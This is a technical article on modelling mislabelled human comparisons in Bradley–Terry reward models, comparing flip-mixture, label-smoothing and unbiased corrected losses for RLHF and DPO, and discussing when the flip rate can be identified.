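# Modelling flipped labels in Bradley–Terry reward models

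## Bradley–Terry reward models and the problem of flipped labels

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people judge to be better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgments and then train a language model to produce responses with high rewards. The judgments are usually comparisons between two responses, and the standard way to turn them into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model allows for some randomness in people's choices, but not for an annotator who knows which response is better and selects the other by mistake. A few such labels can have a large effect on the fitted rewards. One remedy is to add to the model a probability that a recorded label is the reverse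 of the intended one.

### From comparisons to rewards

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an annotator sees a prompt x and two candidate responses and indicates which they prefer. If annotators rank a longer list, developers often convert the ranking into pairs. Each comparison adds one binary label to the dataset.

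Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and Δ for the margin, the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that an annotator prefers the first response as

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 4 gives 98.2%.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive this formula by assuming that each annotator judges a response by its true reward plus a personal bias for that response, and always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, a randomly drawn annotator picks the first response with probability σ(Δ). If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is the closely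 related Thurstone model.

Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. For a recorded label, let Δ be the reward of the response that the annotator marked as preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss on that label is the negative log-likelihood,

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

and training minimises the sum of these losses over the dataset. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, the whole exercise is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Results from the statistics of logistic regression therefore carry over directly.

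The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves every margin and every predicted probability unchanged. Both responses in a comparison normally answer the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt would change nothing. The comparisons therefore don't determine the level of the reward. They do constrain its scale, because a margin is the log-odds of a preference and doubling all the rewards changes the predicted probabilities. Much of the damage from flipped labels is to this scale.

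Each response also appears in very few comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public "arenas" that rank whole language models by the same formula. One arena had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward-model dataset typically compares each response once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. In an arena, one can count how often the weaker model wins, but when each pair has only one label, the only evidence that the label is a mistake comes from rewards the model has learned on other pairs.

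Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If a language model π maximises expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model π_ref (a measure of how far its responses have drifted), then π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the margin. DPO uses this implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, so a result about flipped labels in DPO is also a result about a Bradley–Terry reward with this parametrisation.

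### Choice randomness and slips

A label can favour the response with the lower reward for two different reasons. The first is the randomness already in the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators weigh things differently, so when two responses have similar rewards, many annotators will prefer the one with the slightly lower reward. This becomes less likely as the difference in reward grows, because a large difference outweighs almost any personal bias. Replacing the logistic function with the Gaussian one does not change this.

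The second reason is that the annotator may misread the question, swap left and right, or click without looking, so the dataset records the opposite of the choice he or she would have made. The intended label is the choice drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, the recorded label is the one in the dataset, and the flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the intended label. Such slips don't depend on how much better one response is, so to a first approximation ε is the same at every margin. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early and influential RLHF paper, allowed for random responses for this reason.

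The two sources are hard to tell apart when the responses have similar rewards, but easy to tell apart when the rewards differ widely. At Δ = 4, the lower-reward response wins 1.8% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. With a flip rate of 10%, it wins 11.4% of the time (90% of 1.8% plus 10% of 98.2%). The table gives the same calculation at other margins. Its last column gives the margin that an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores flips, would estimate from unlimited comparisons of one such pair.

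| True margin | Lower reward wins, no flips | Lower reward wins, 10% flips | Margin from an ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.5% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 2.05 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 2.19 |

The fitted margin cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, however large the true margin is. A slightly better response keeps most of its advantage, but much better and overwhelmingly better responses end up with nearly the same fitted margin.

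Annotators also disagree because they hold different values, so Halpern and colleagues object to treating conflicting labels as noisy observations of one shared truth. If 10% of annotators sincerely prefer the response that the other 90% reject, the recorded labels look just as they would under a 10% flip rate on an easy pair. A flip model will count those annotators as mistaken, which is reasonable for an arithmetic question but doubtful for a political one.

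### What ignoring slips does to the fit

Suppose the current rewards score the rejected response higher than the preferred one by m, so that the recorded label contradicts the model. The loss is log(1 + e^m), which is close to m when m is large (4.02 at m = 4 and 8.00 at m = 8). Its slope with respect to the margin is σ(m), which is 0.982 at m = 4 and approaches 1 as m grows. A label that agrees with the model at a margin of 4 has a slope of only 0.018, in the opposite direction. Balancing one contradicting label therefore takes about 55 agreeing labels at a margin of 4, and about 3,000 at a margin of 8.

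This weighting would be exactly right if the Bradley–Terry model were correct, because only about 1 in 56 labels would contradict a margin of 4. With a 10% flip rate, about 1 in 9 do, and the margin has to shrink until the pulls from agreeing and contradicting labels balance again. The slope never exceeds 1, so outliers do less harm than under a squared error, where their pull grows without limit. But the slope never falls back either, so a flipped label keeps pulling at nearly full strength however much evidence the rest of the dataset supplies that it is wrong.

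Flipped labels on easy pairs also harm predictions on hard ones, because a reward model uses the same parameters for both. Suppose a reward has a single feature and a single weight, whose true value is 1. Half of the comparisons are hard, with a true margin of 1, and half are easy, with a true margin of 8. If 10% of all labels are flipped and the ordinary model is fitted with unlimited data, the hard pairs alone would give a weight of 0.78. Both halves together give about 0.29, because a change in the weight shifts the predicted margin eight times as much on an easy pair as on a hard one. On the hard pairs, the first response truly wins 73% of the time and wins 68% of the recorded labels, but the fitted model predicts 57%. Most of the error on the hard pairs, where the reward model is actually needed, therefore comes from flipped labels on the easy pairs.

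Something very similar happens in experimental psychology. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, fit curves that relate the strength of a stimulus to the proportion of correct answers. In their example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials in a two-alternative visual detection task. The observer makes no errors at the strongest stimulus until the last trial, then blinks, has to guess, and guesses wrong. That error lowers the block's score from 100% to 98% and the slope of the fitted curve from 1.045 to 0.560. When Wichmann and Hill include a small rate of lapses (errors that do not depend on the stimulus) in the fit, the slope is 1.062, close to its original value.

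They acknowledge that the example might look exaggerated. The lapse fell on a stimulus much stronger than the others, and in their account the size of the bias depends heavily on which stimulus levels the experimenter samples. For reward models, it depends similarly on how many of the comparisons are easy. Flipped labels bias an ordinary fit rather little when all the pairs are close, but they can bias it a lot when the dataset mixes close pairs with easy ones.

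How much the loss of scale matters depends on how the developer uses the reward. There is an argument that it matters little. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons and a separately fitted reward for every response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn rival. A uniform flip rate below one half moves all of these averages towards 50% by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Sun and colleagues argue that downstream optimisation needs only a correct ordering, which is plainly true for picking the best of several responses.

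The case is weaker for RLHF proper. The optimal language model weights each response by e^(r/β), so the size of the gaps matters as well as their order. With β = 1, a true margin of 4 multiplies the odds of the better response by 55, while the compressed margin of 2.05 multiplies them by less than 8. Lowering β partly compensates, but no single β can undo the compression because it is uneven. The guarantee about order also holds only in the idealised setting. A real reward model has shared parameters and one label per pair, so the shrinkage may not be equal in every direction.

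### Where the idea of an added error probability came from

Statisticians, psychologists and economists all arrived at much the same correction well before anyone trained a reward model. In statistics the usual reference is Copas (1988), who proposed a simple model for binary regression in which a small number of responses are misrecorded. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, describe the probability of a wrong label in his model as constant and the same in both directions, which makes it equivalent to the flip rate ε of a Bradley–Terry model. Copas may not have been the first, since *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) also credits a 1987 paper by Ekholm and Palmgren. In psychophysics the same quantity is called the lapse rate. For a choice between two alternatives, Wichmann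 and Hill's curve is algebraically identical to the flip-mixture likelihood, ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), if σ(Δ) replaces their curve for an observer who never lapses. Economists who study choices between gambles use a related quantity, the "tremble", which Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared with models in which the preferences themselves are random or have noise added to them. Moffatt and Peters (2001), in *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, define a tremble as a decision made completely at random. Such a decision matches the intended choice half the time, so a random-response rate of λ is a flip rate of λ/2.

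## The flip-mixture likelihood and how it treats a contradicted label

The statisticians, psychologists and economists who added an error probability to their models all changed the probability that the model assigns to a recorded answer. For a reward model, this change takes about one line of code. It has little effect on labels that agree with the current rewards, but it removes most of the influence of labels that strongly contradict them.

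### A two-step account of a recorded label

Suppose that the annotator first chooses between the two responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that a slip then reverses this choice with probability ε on its way into the dataset. As before, Δ is the reward of the response that the label marks as preferred minus the reward of the other. There are two ways to end up with this label. The annotator may have chosen the marked response, which has probability σ(Δ), and made no slip. Or the annotator may have chosen the other response, which has probability σ(−Δ), and slipped. Adding the two cases gives

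q = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ),

and since σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ), this simplifies to the flip-mixture likelihood,

q = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

Training minimises the sum of −log q over the dataset, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when ε = 0. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the equivalent form q = ½ + (½ − ε) tanh(Δ/2), which makes it clear that flips shrink the distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, at every margin.

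The same formula has several names. *Optimal linear estimation under unknown nonlinear transform* (2015) calls it flipped logistic regression. In image classification, *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) calls it a "forward" correction, because it passes the model's predictions forward through the noise model before comparing them with the labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) calls it a flip channel and uses it to fit a Bradley–Terry reward to experts' comparisons of crystals.

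The tremble model from economics makes a different assumption about the annotator but leads to the same likelihood. It assumes that the annotator chooses by tossing a fair coin with probability λ and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the recorded label is then λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(Δ), which is the flip-mixture likelihood with ε = λ/2. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the coin-toss version for choices made by language models, on the assumption that they treat difficult choices as a toss-up. The two versions give every label the same probability, so no number of labels could distinguish them. Because λ is twice ε, confusing the versions when comparing rates from different papers leads to an error of a factor of two.

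Both versions assume that slips are independent of one another, equally likely in both directions, and unrelated to the margin, though some of these assumptions are safer than others.

Label flips aren't independent if one annotator reads the instructions backwards. The formula may still give the right probability for each of that annotator's labels taken alone, but it doesn't account for nearly all of them being wrong together.

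Symmetry would be a strong assumption in ordinary classification. An annotator may overlook a tumour more often than imagine one, so Patrini and colleagues allow a separate probability for each kind of error. Symmetry is more plausible for comparisons, because which response comes first is arbitrary. If the developer randomises the positions, an annotator who clicks on the left-hand response without reading produces labels equivalent to coin tosses, but randomising doesn't help if careless annotators favour the longer response.

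The third assumption is the most open to dispute. Sun and colleagues simulate annotators as more error-prone when responses have similar scores, and consider this more realistic than flipping labels at random. In their simulation, the probability of a correct label is σ(βΔ), where β sets the quality of the annotation and Δ is the better response's true margin. This is the Bradley–Terry model with all rewards multiplied by β, so an ordinary fit absorbs these errors into the scale of the reward. If annotators almost never mislabel easy pairs, ε has little to correct.

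### The flip posterior and the pull of a label

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6, one response gives 102 and the other gives 112, and the current reward model scores the correct response higher by 4. The recorded label marks 112 as the better answer, so Δ = −4. How likely is it that the label was flipped?

According to the Bradley–Terry model, in 1,000 comparisons with this margin, annotators intend to choose the higher-reward response in 982 and the lower-reward response in 18. With a flip rate of 10%, about 98 of the 982 become labels for the lower-reward response, and about 16 of the 18 stay as intended. Of the resulting 114 labels for the lower-reward response, 98 are therefore flips, or 86%.

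In general, the flip posterior is the share of q that comes from the second case,

τ = εσ(−Δ) / q.

The log-odds that a label is flipped are log[τ/(1 − τ)] = −Δ − log[(1 − ε)/ε]. If the rewards contradict the label by 4 and the flip rate is 10%, the log-odds of a flip are 4 − 2.2 = 1.8. At this flip rate, a label is more likely than not to be flipped once the rewards contradict it by more than 2.2.

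The flip posterior also determines how hard the label pulls on the rewards during training. Differentiating log q with respect to the margin gives (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)/q, which one can rearrange as

(1 − τ)σ(−Δ) − τσ(Δ).

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry pull towards the recorded label, weighted by the probability that the label is faithful, and the second is the same kind of pull towards the reversed label, weighted by the probability of a flip. Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, derives the same result for a label-flipping classifier that Bootkrajang and Kabán proposed in 2012. The gradient is the same as in standard logistic regression, except that the posterior probability of each true label replaces the label. One can therefore fit the model with ordinary software by entering each comparison twice, once as recorded with weight 1 − τ and once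 reversed with weight τ. The fitting then alternates between refitting the rewards and recomputing the weights.

Since σ(Δ) + σ(−Δ) = 1, the expression simplifies further to σ(−Δ) − τ. Here σ(−Δ) is the model's probability, before conditioning on the label, that the annotator intended the opposite of what was recorded, and τ is the same probability after conditioning on the label. The pull is the difference between the two, so a label moves the rewards only to the extent that it changes the estimate of what the annotator intended.

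For the arithmetic question, the flip mixture gives q = 0.114 and a loss of 2.17, compared with 4.02 for the ordinary loss. Its pull is 0.98 − 0.86 = 0.12, about an eighth of the ordinary pull. At Δ = −8, its pull is below 0.003.

In the coin-toss version, the probability that the label came from a coin toss is ε/q, and the pull is the ordinary pull multiplied by 1 − ε/q. For the arithmetic question, the probability of a coin toss is 87%, slightly above the flip posterior of 86%, because a coin toss can also land on the response the annotator would have chosen anyway. The two probabilities are very different for labels that agree with the rewards. At Δ = 4, there is an 11% chance of a coin toss but only a 0.2% chance of a reversed label. A developer would use the coin-toss probability to find annotators who are not paying attention and the flip posterior to find labels to distrust.

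The pull of the flip mixture, plotted against the margin Δ, is a symmetric hump. It peaks at Δ = −½ log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is −1.1 for a flip rate of 10%, and falls towards zero on both sides. A label that contradicts the rewards by 4 therefore has the same pull as one that agrees with them by 1.8. The loss levels off where the pull fades. Because any label may have been flipped, its probability always lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the loss stays between −log(1 − ε), about 0.11 for a flip rate of 10%, and −log ε. The next table shows how these quantities depend on the assumed flip rate.

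| Assumed flip rate | Greatest pull | Margin at which it occurs | Margin below which a flip is more likely than not | Upper limit of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | −2.30 | −4.60 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.63 | −1.47 | −2.94 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 0.50 | −1.10 | −2.20 | 2.30 |
| 20% | 0.33 | −0.69 | −1.39 | 1.61 |

Even a very small flip rate greatly reduces the pull of the most strongly contradicted labels. With ε = 1%, the pull at Δ = −8 is 0.03 instead of 1.

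The flip mixture corrects the imbalance that compresses margins in an ordinary fit. At a margin of 4, a 10% flip rate produces one contradicting label for every 7.7 agreeing ones. Under the ordinary loss, a contradicting label pulls on the margin 55 times as hard as an agreeing one. Under the flip mixture, the pulls are 0.124 and 0.016, a ratio of 7.7, so the total pulls cancel at the true margin of 4 rather than at the compressed margin of 2.05.

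### Local minima and wrongly discounted labels

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the margin. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total loss is also convex in the weights, and training reaches the same fit from any starting point unless several fits tie for the lowest loss. The flip-mixture loss is convex only at margins above the point where its gradient, and so its pull on the rewards, is strongest. At a flip rate of 10%, a label that contradicts the rewards by more than 1.1 lies on the concave part of the curve, where a larger contradiction produces a weaker pull.

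Training with the flip mixture can go wrong with only two labels. Suppose that a reward has a single feature with weight w. One recorded label favours a positive w, on a pair of responses whose feature values differ by 10. The other favours a negative w, on a pair whose values differ by 1. The ordinary loss has one minimum, at w = 0.28, and the flip mixture with ε = 10% has a minimum at almost the same place. But if training of the flip mixture starts with w below about −0.55, the first label is so improbable under the model that it contributes a smaller gradient than the second. Gradient descent then keeps making w more negative, and the first label ends up being treated as a flip, even though the loss approaches 2.41, compared with 0.97 at the minimum near w = 0.28.

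In a reward model, the corresponding danger is that the model learns something false early in training and then discounts the labels that would correct it. Suppose most of the preferred responses in a dataset are long, and the model learns to reward length too much. Correct labels that favour short answers then contradict the rewards, say by 4, and each gets a flip posterior of 86%, even though none is a flip and these labels are the most useful for correcting the model. The flip posterior is only as good as the rewards used to compute it. Tibshirani makes the same objection to methods that filter out suspicious training examples, since a badly fitting example may be an important exception or a sign that the model's assumptions are poor.

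When a pair has many labels and its own margin, the flip mixture mainly slows learning. If the true margin is 4 and the model's current margin is −4, the average pull towards the truth is 0.87 under the ordinary loss and 0.11 under the flip mixture. Local minima appear when many comparisons share the same parameters and each pair has only one label, as in reward modelling.

There is some evidence that local minima matter in practice, though not from language models. Tibshirani reports that Bootkrajang and Kabán noted the problem themselves. They tested their model on 62 colon tissue samples, nine of which biologists suspect are mislabelled. The model gave a flip posterior above one half to seven of the nine and to none of the others, but according to Tibshirani this took 20 training runs because the objective is non-convex. The model also had to learn the flip probabilities, which is harder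 than using a known rate.

The usual precaution is to begin with ordinary training. Luo and colleagues, who give each comparison its own reliability weight w, start from a finished DPO fit. Their likelihood is unchanged if every reward margin changes sign and every w becomes 1 − w, so it has a mirror-image solution that treats nearly all the labels as wrong. Starting from the DPO fit selects the solution that treats nearly all the labels as correct. A single flip rate fixed below one half rules out the complete mirror image, but not partial ones like that in the two-label example.

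DPO has a small advantage here because it normally starts with the language model equal to its reference model, so every margin is zero. At Δ = 0 the flip posterior equals ε for every label, and the pull is ½ − ε. The first training step is the ordinary DPO step multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and no label loses influence relative to another until the margins have grown. Whether this is enough depends on what the model learns first. An ordinary fit used as a starting point can also have learned the wrong thing from flipped labels.

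### Label smoothing

Two other losses use the same flip rate ε and look similar enough that readers often confuse them with the flip mixture. One is label smoothing, called conservative DPO (cDPO) when applied to DPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive it from the flip mixture. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality), so

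−log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

The left-hand side is the flip-mixture loss, and the right-hand side is the smoothed loss. They are equal at Δ = 0, where both terms of the average are the same, but the gap grows quickly as the label becomes implausible. For ε = 10%, the flip-mixture loss is 2.17 and the smoothed loss is 3.62 at Δ = −4. At Δ = −8, they are 2.30 and 7.20. The bound is therefore loosest for the labels that the flip mixture was designed to handle.

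Because −log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + Δ, the label-smoothing loss equals the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus εΔ, a penalty proportional to the margin of each recorded label. Its pull on the margin is σ(−Δ) − ε, while the flip mixture's is σ(−Δ) − τ. Smoothing therefore treats every label as equally likely to be flipped, whatever the rest of the data imply about it.

The pull from smoothing changes sign where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this as training until the predicted preference matches a "soft" label, which is 90% for ε = 10%. The corresponding margin is 2.2, and smoothing pushes down any larger margin, even when the label is correct. This can reduce overfitting by preventing a flexible model from driving the margin on each training pair to infinity. But 10% flips already limit the margins in an ordinary fit to 2.2,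 so smoothing compresses large margins further, whereas the flip mixture would undo the compression.

The difference is clearest at ε = 50%. The flip-mixture likelihood is then ½ for every margin, so the label has no effect on the rewards, as it should when it carries no information. The smoothed loss pulls the two rewards together, as if the label were evidence that the responses are equally good. That would be right if half of a large group of annotators had preferred each response, but not for a single label decided by a coin toss.

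### The unbiased flip-corrected loss

The other loss starts from a different requirement. Chowdhury and colleagues want a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the intended label. Let ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) be the ordinary loss. The requirement is that the corrected loss on the intended label, weighted by 1 − ε, plus the corrected loss on its reverse, weighted by ε, add up to ℓ(Δ). The solution is

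[(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO training with this loss robust DPO (rDPO), and they note that it applies equally to an explicit reward model. In Patrini and colleagues' terms, this is a "backward" correction because it applies the inverse of the flipping process to the loss, whereas a forward correction applies the process itself to the predictions.

For the Bradley–Terry model the formula simplifies a good deal. Since ℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ, the unbiased loss is

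ℓ(Δ) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]Δ.

Smoothing penalises a larger margin, while the unbiased correction rewards it. In their original form, the two formulas differ only in a sign and a constant factor, so they are easy to misprint. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) prints the smoothed loss with a minus sign between its two terms. The printed formula is the unbiased loss multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and would lead to the same fit as the unbiased loss.

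For an intended label with Δ = 4 and a flip rate of 10%, the unbiased loss is −0.48 if the record is faithful (probability 90%) and 4.52 if it is reversed (probability 10%). The average is 0.018, which is the ordinary loss on the intended label. The average pull is also the same as it would be without flips. Out of ten labels, nine faithful labels pull with 0.143 each and one flipped label pulls against them with 1.107, which leaves 0.018 per label.

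The correction thus works only on average. It never identifies a doubtful label, and a contradicted label has more influence than under the ordinary loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive than those of DPO, in the right direction when the label is faithful and in the wrong direction when it is flipped. They rely on faithful labels being in the majority. The next table compares the pulls and losses for ε = 10%.

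| Loss | Pull | Pull at Δ = −4 | Pull at Δ = 0 | Pull at Δ = 4 | Loss at Δ = −4 | Loss at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | σ(−Δ) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Flip mixture | σ(−Δ) − τ | 0.124 | 0.400 | 0.016 | 2.17 | 0.12 |
| Label smoothing | σ(−Δ) − ε | 0.882 | 0.400 | −0.082 | 3.62 | 0.42 |
| Unbiased flip-corrected | σ(−Δ) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.143 | 4.52 | −0.48 |

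As Δ goes to minus infinity, the pull tends to 1 for the ordinary loss, 0.9 for smoothing and 1.125 for the unbiased loss, but returns to zero for the flip mixture. In robust statistics, methods with this property are called redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two further variants lack it, conclude that no existing alignment method has it, and propose a new loss that does. Their comparison leaves out the flip mixture, which also has the property, at least if the reward's gradients stay bounded. They also call DPO, cDPO and rDPO "bounded", meaning that a single label has limited influence on the fit, although the losses themselves have no upper limit.

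The unbiased loss has no lower limit either, because a recorded label's pull towards a larger margin never fades to zero. For ε = 10%, it is always more than 0.125. This is harmless when the same pair has many labels, since the opposing labels pull back. But with one label per pair, a network flexible enough to fit each label separately can reduce the loss indefinitely by enlarging every recorded margin, including those of flipped labels. The ordinary loss also favours ever larger margins here, but its pull fades to zero as they grow.

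The unbiased loss is also noisy. Chowdhury and colleagues give an expression for its variance in which, before division by 1 − 2ε, flips contribute ε(1 − ε) times the squared difference between the losses on the label and on its reverse. That difference equals the margin in size, so the variance grows with the square of the margin. After the division, with ε = 0.1 and a margin of 4, the standard deviation is 1.5 for a loss whose average is 0.018. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε) makes the noise much larger as ε approaches one half. Patrini and colleagues warn of the same instability when inverting the flipping process.

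The unbiased loss has the advantage of being convex in the margin, because it differs from the ordinary loss only by a linear term. It therefore has none of the flip mixture's local minima when the reward is linear in its parameters, and a poor initialization can't cause it to discount correct labels.

Chowdhury and colleagues give another reason for preferring it. They object that the flip mixture and label smoothing are both biased, since their average over random flips differs from the ordinary loss on the intended label, and that the log-odds of a preference under the flip mixture differ from those without flips. Both statements are true, but they are weak objections to the flip mixture. The log-odds of the recorded labels differ from those of the intended ones, and a correct model of the recorded labels has to reproduce that difference. The loss also doesn't need to be unbiased, as long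 as minimising it leads to the right rewards. Patrini and colleagues prove that, with a known flip rate and a sufficiently flexible model, the forward correction has the same minimiser on noisy data as the ordinary loss has on clean data. They acknowledge that this is weaker than unbiasedness because it concerns only the minimiser, but in their image and text classification experiments the forward correction did better than the backward one.

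## When the flip rate can be told apart from the reward

Patrini and colleagues' guarantee for the forward correction assumes a known flip rate. Developers rarely know it and would like to estimate it from the same comparisons as the rewards. This works only if the flip rate is identifiable, which means that no other flip rate, combined with other rewards, gives each possible label the same probability as the true flip rate and rewards do. If it isn't identifiable, collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. Identifiability depends on how wide the margins are and how far the reward model restricts them.

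### Flips look like a smaller reward scale

For small margins the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(Δ) ≈ ½ + Δ/4. Suppose that one knows the margins up to a common scale s, so that the true margin of a pair is sΔ. The flip-mixture likelihood is then approximately

½ + (1 − 2ε)sΔ/4,

in which ε and s appear only as a product. A flip rate of 10% with a scale of 1 gives a product of 0.8, and so does a flip rate of zero with a scale of 0.8. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, describe the same relation for binary outcomes in general: errors that are unrelated to the explanatory variables shrink the effect of every variable on the recorded outcome by one common factor, which for symmetric flips is 1 − 2ε.

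The two explanations can be told apart at large margins, where the curve with flips stays below 90% while the curve without flips keeps rising towards 100%. The last column of the next table gives the number of labels at which the gap between the two probabilities equals one standard error of the observed frequency, if the 10% flip rate is the true one.

| Δ | Better response wins, ε = 10%, scale 1 | Better response wins, ε = 0, scale 0.8 | Labels needed |
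|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.80% | 59.87% | 460,000 |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% | 8,200 |
| 2 | 80.5% | 83.2% | 210 |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% | 18 |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.8% | 9 |

A gap of one standard error is weak evidence, and a gap of two takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed falls steeply as the margin grows because the two curves have the same slope at zero and first differ in the cubic term. For small margins, the gap therefore grows with the cube of the margin, and halving the margin multiplies the number of labels needed by about 64.

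A dataset of close pairs thus contains almost no information about the flip rate. This hardly affects predictions for other close pairs, which depend on the same product, but it matters for easy pairs and for RLHF, which depend on the reward scale itself. Fixing β in DPO does not determine the scale either, because training can still enlarge the log-probability ratios.

Even at large margins, a curve that levels off is evidence of flips only if the logistic function is right for the intended choices. Suppose no label is flipped, but a fifth of the annotators care very little about what the reward measures and choose with a scale of 0.1 instead of 1. At Δ = 4 the better response wins 90.5% of the time, close to the 88.6% that a flip rate of 10% would give. At Δ = 8 the figures are 93.8% and 90.0%, so one could tell the two apart, but only with enough very easy pairs. Hug (2010), in *The Effect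 of Misclassifications in Probit Models*, makes this point about a closely related econometric model, whose error rates are identified only through the assumed shape of the curve.

### One pair per prompt

The comparison above took the margins as known up to a scale. A reward model has to learn them from the same labels. Suppose that each prompt has only two responses and that the reward can take any value for each of them. If annotators record the first response as better with frequency f, then the margin

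Δ = log[(f − ε)/(1 − ε − f)]

reproduces that frequency exactly for any flip rate smaller than both f and 1 − f. A pair with f = 70% fits a margin of 0.85 and no flips, a margin of 1.10 and 10% flips, or a margin of 1.61 and 20% flips. The same is true of every other pair, so no flip rate is identifiable, even with unlimited labels on every pair.

The labels give an upper limit on the flip rate ε. Under the flip mixture, the less popular response in any pair wins at least a fraction ε of the time, so ε cannot exceed the smallest minority share in the dataset. If annotators choose one response over another 98% of the time, the flip rate is at most 2%.

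Usually each pair has only one label, so one cannot even observe these frequencies. A sufficiently flexible reward model can make the margin in favour of every recorded label arbitrarily large, which pushes the likelihood of each label towards 1 − ε. The best fit is then ε = 0, however many labels are wrong.

Some economists accept that such data give only a range and try to narrow it. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) derives bounds on the true choice probability from fairly weak assumptions. One is that we know which kind of misreporting is more likely. For example, people who receive social assistance are more likely to misreport it than people who don't. For comparisons, a natural weak assumption is a ceiling on the flip rate ε. The resulting range for the margin is widest for easy pairs. If ε is at most 10%, an observed frequency of 70%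 implies a margin between 0.85 and 1.10, while a frequency of 88% implies a margin between 1.99 and 3.66.

### What a third response and shared features add

Now suppose the prompt has three responses, A, B and C, and annotators compare all three pairs many times. The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. If the margins of A over B and B over C are both 2 and the flip rate is 10%, A beats B in 80.5% of the labels, B beats C in 80.5%, and A beats C in 88.6%. A model without flips, fitted to the first two frequencies, gives margins of 1.42 each and predicts that A beats C 94.4% of the time. The observed frequency is lower than this prediction, which shows that the model without flips is wrong.

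The flip rate even has a closed form here. For each pair, let m be the winning share minus the losing share, so that A against B has m = 0.609. Because m = (1 − 2ε)tanh(Δ/2), the addition rule for tanh gives

(1 − 2ε)² = m_AB · m_BC · m_AC / (m_AB + m_BC − m_AC).

With the frequencies above, the right-hand side is 0.64, so 1 − 2ε = 0.8 and ε = 10%.

This can fail in several ways in practice. If A and B are equally good, the numerator and denominator are both zero, and any flip rate up to the usual limit fits. If the margins are small, the evidence is very weak. For margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the ordinary fit predicts 68.9% for A against C, while the true frequency is 68.5%. Three frequencies are only just enough to determine two margins and a flip rate, so they can't also test whether flips are the right explanation. Four responses make that test possible because they give six frequencies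 for four unknowns. Pairs taken from one annotator's ranking are less useful than they look, because a ranking is consistent by construction and one misplaced response can reverse several pairs together.

Features that many prompts share can help separate the flip rate from the reward, just as a third response can. If the reward has a single feature with weight w, and that feature differs by one unit in some pairs and by two units in others, the margins are w and 2w, and the calculation is the same as for A, B and C. But if the only feature is whether an answer is correct, every pair with one correct and one incorrect answer has the same margin w. If the correct answer then wins 80% of the labels, w = 1.39 without flips fits as well as w = 1.95 with 10% flips.

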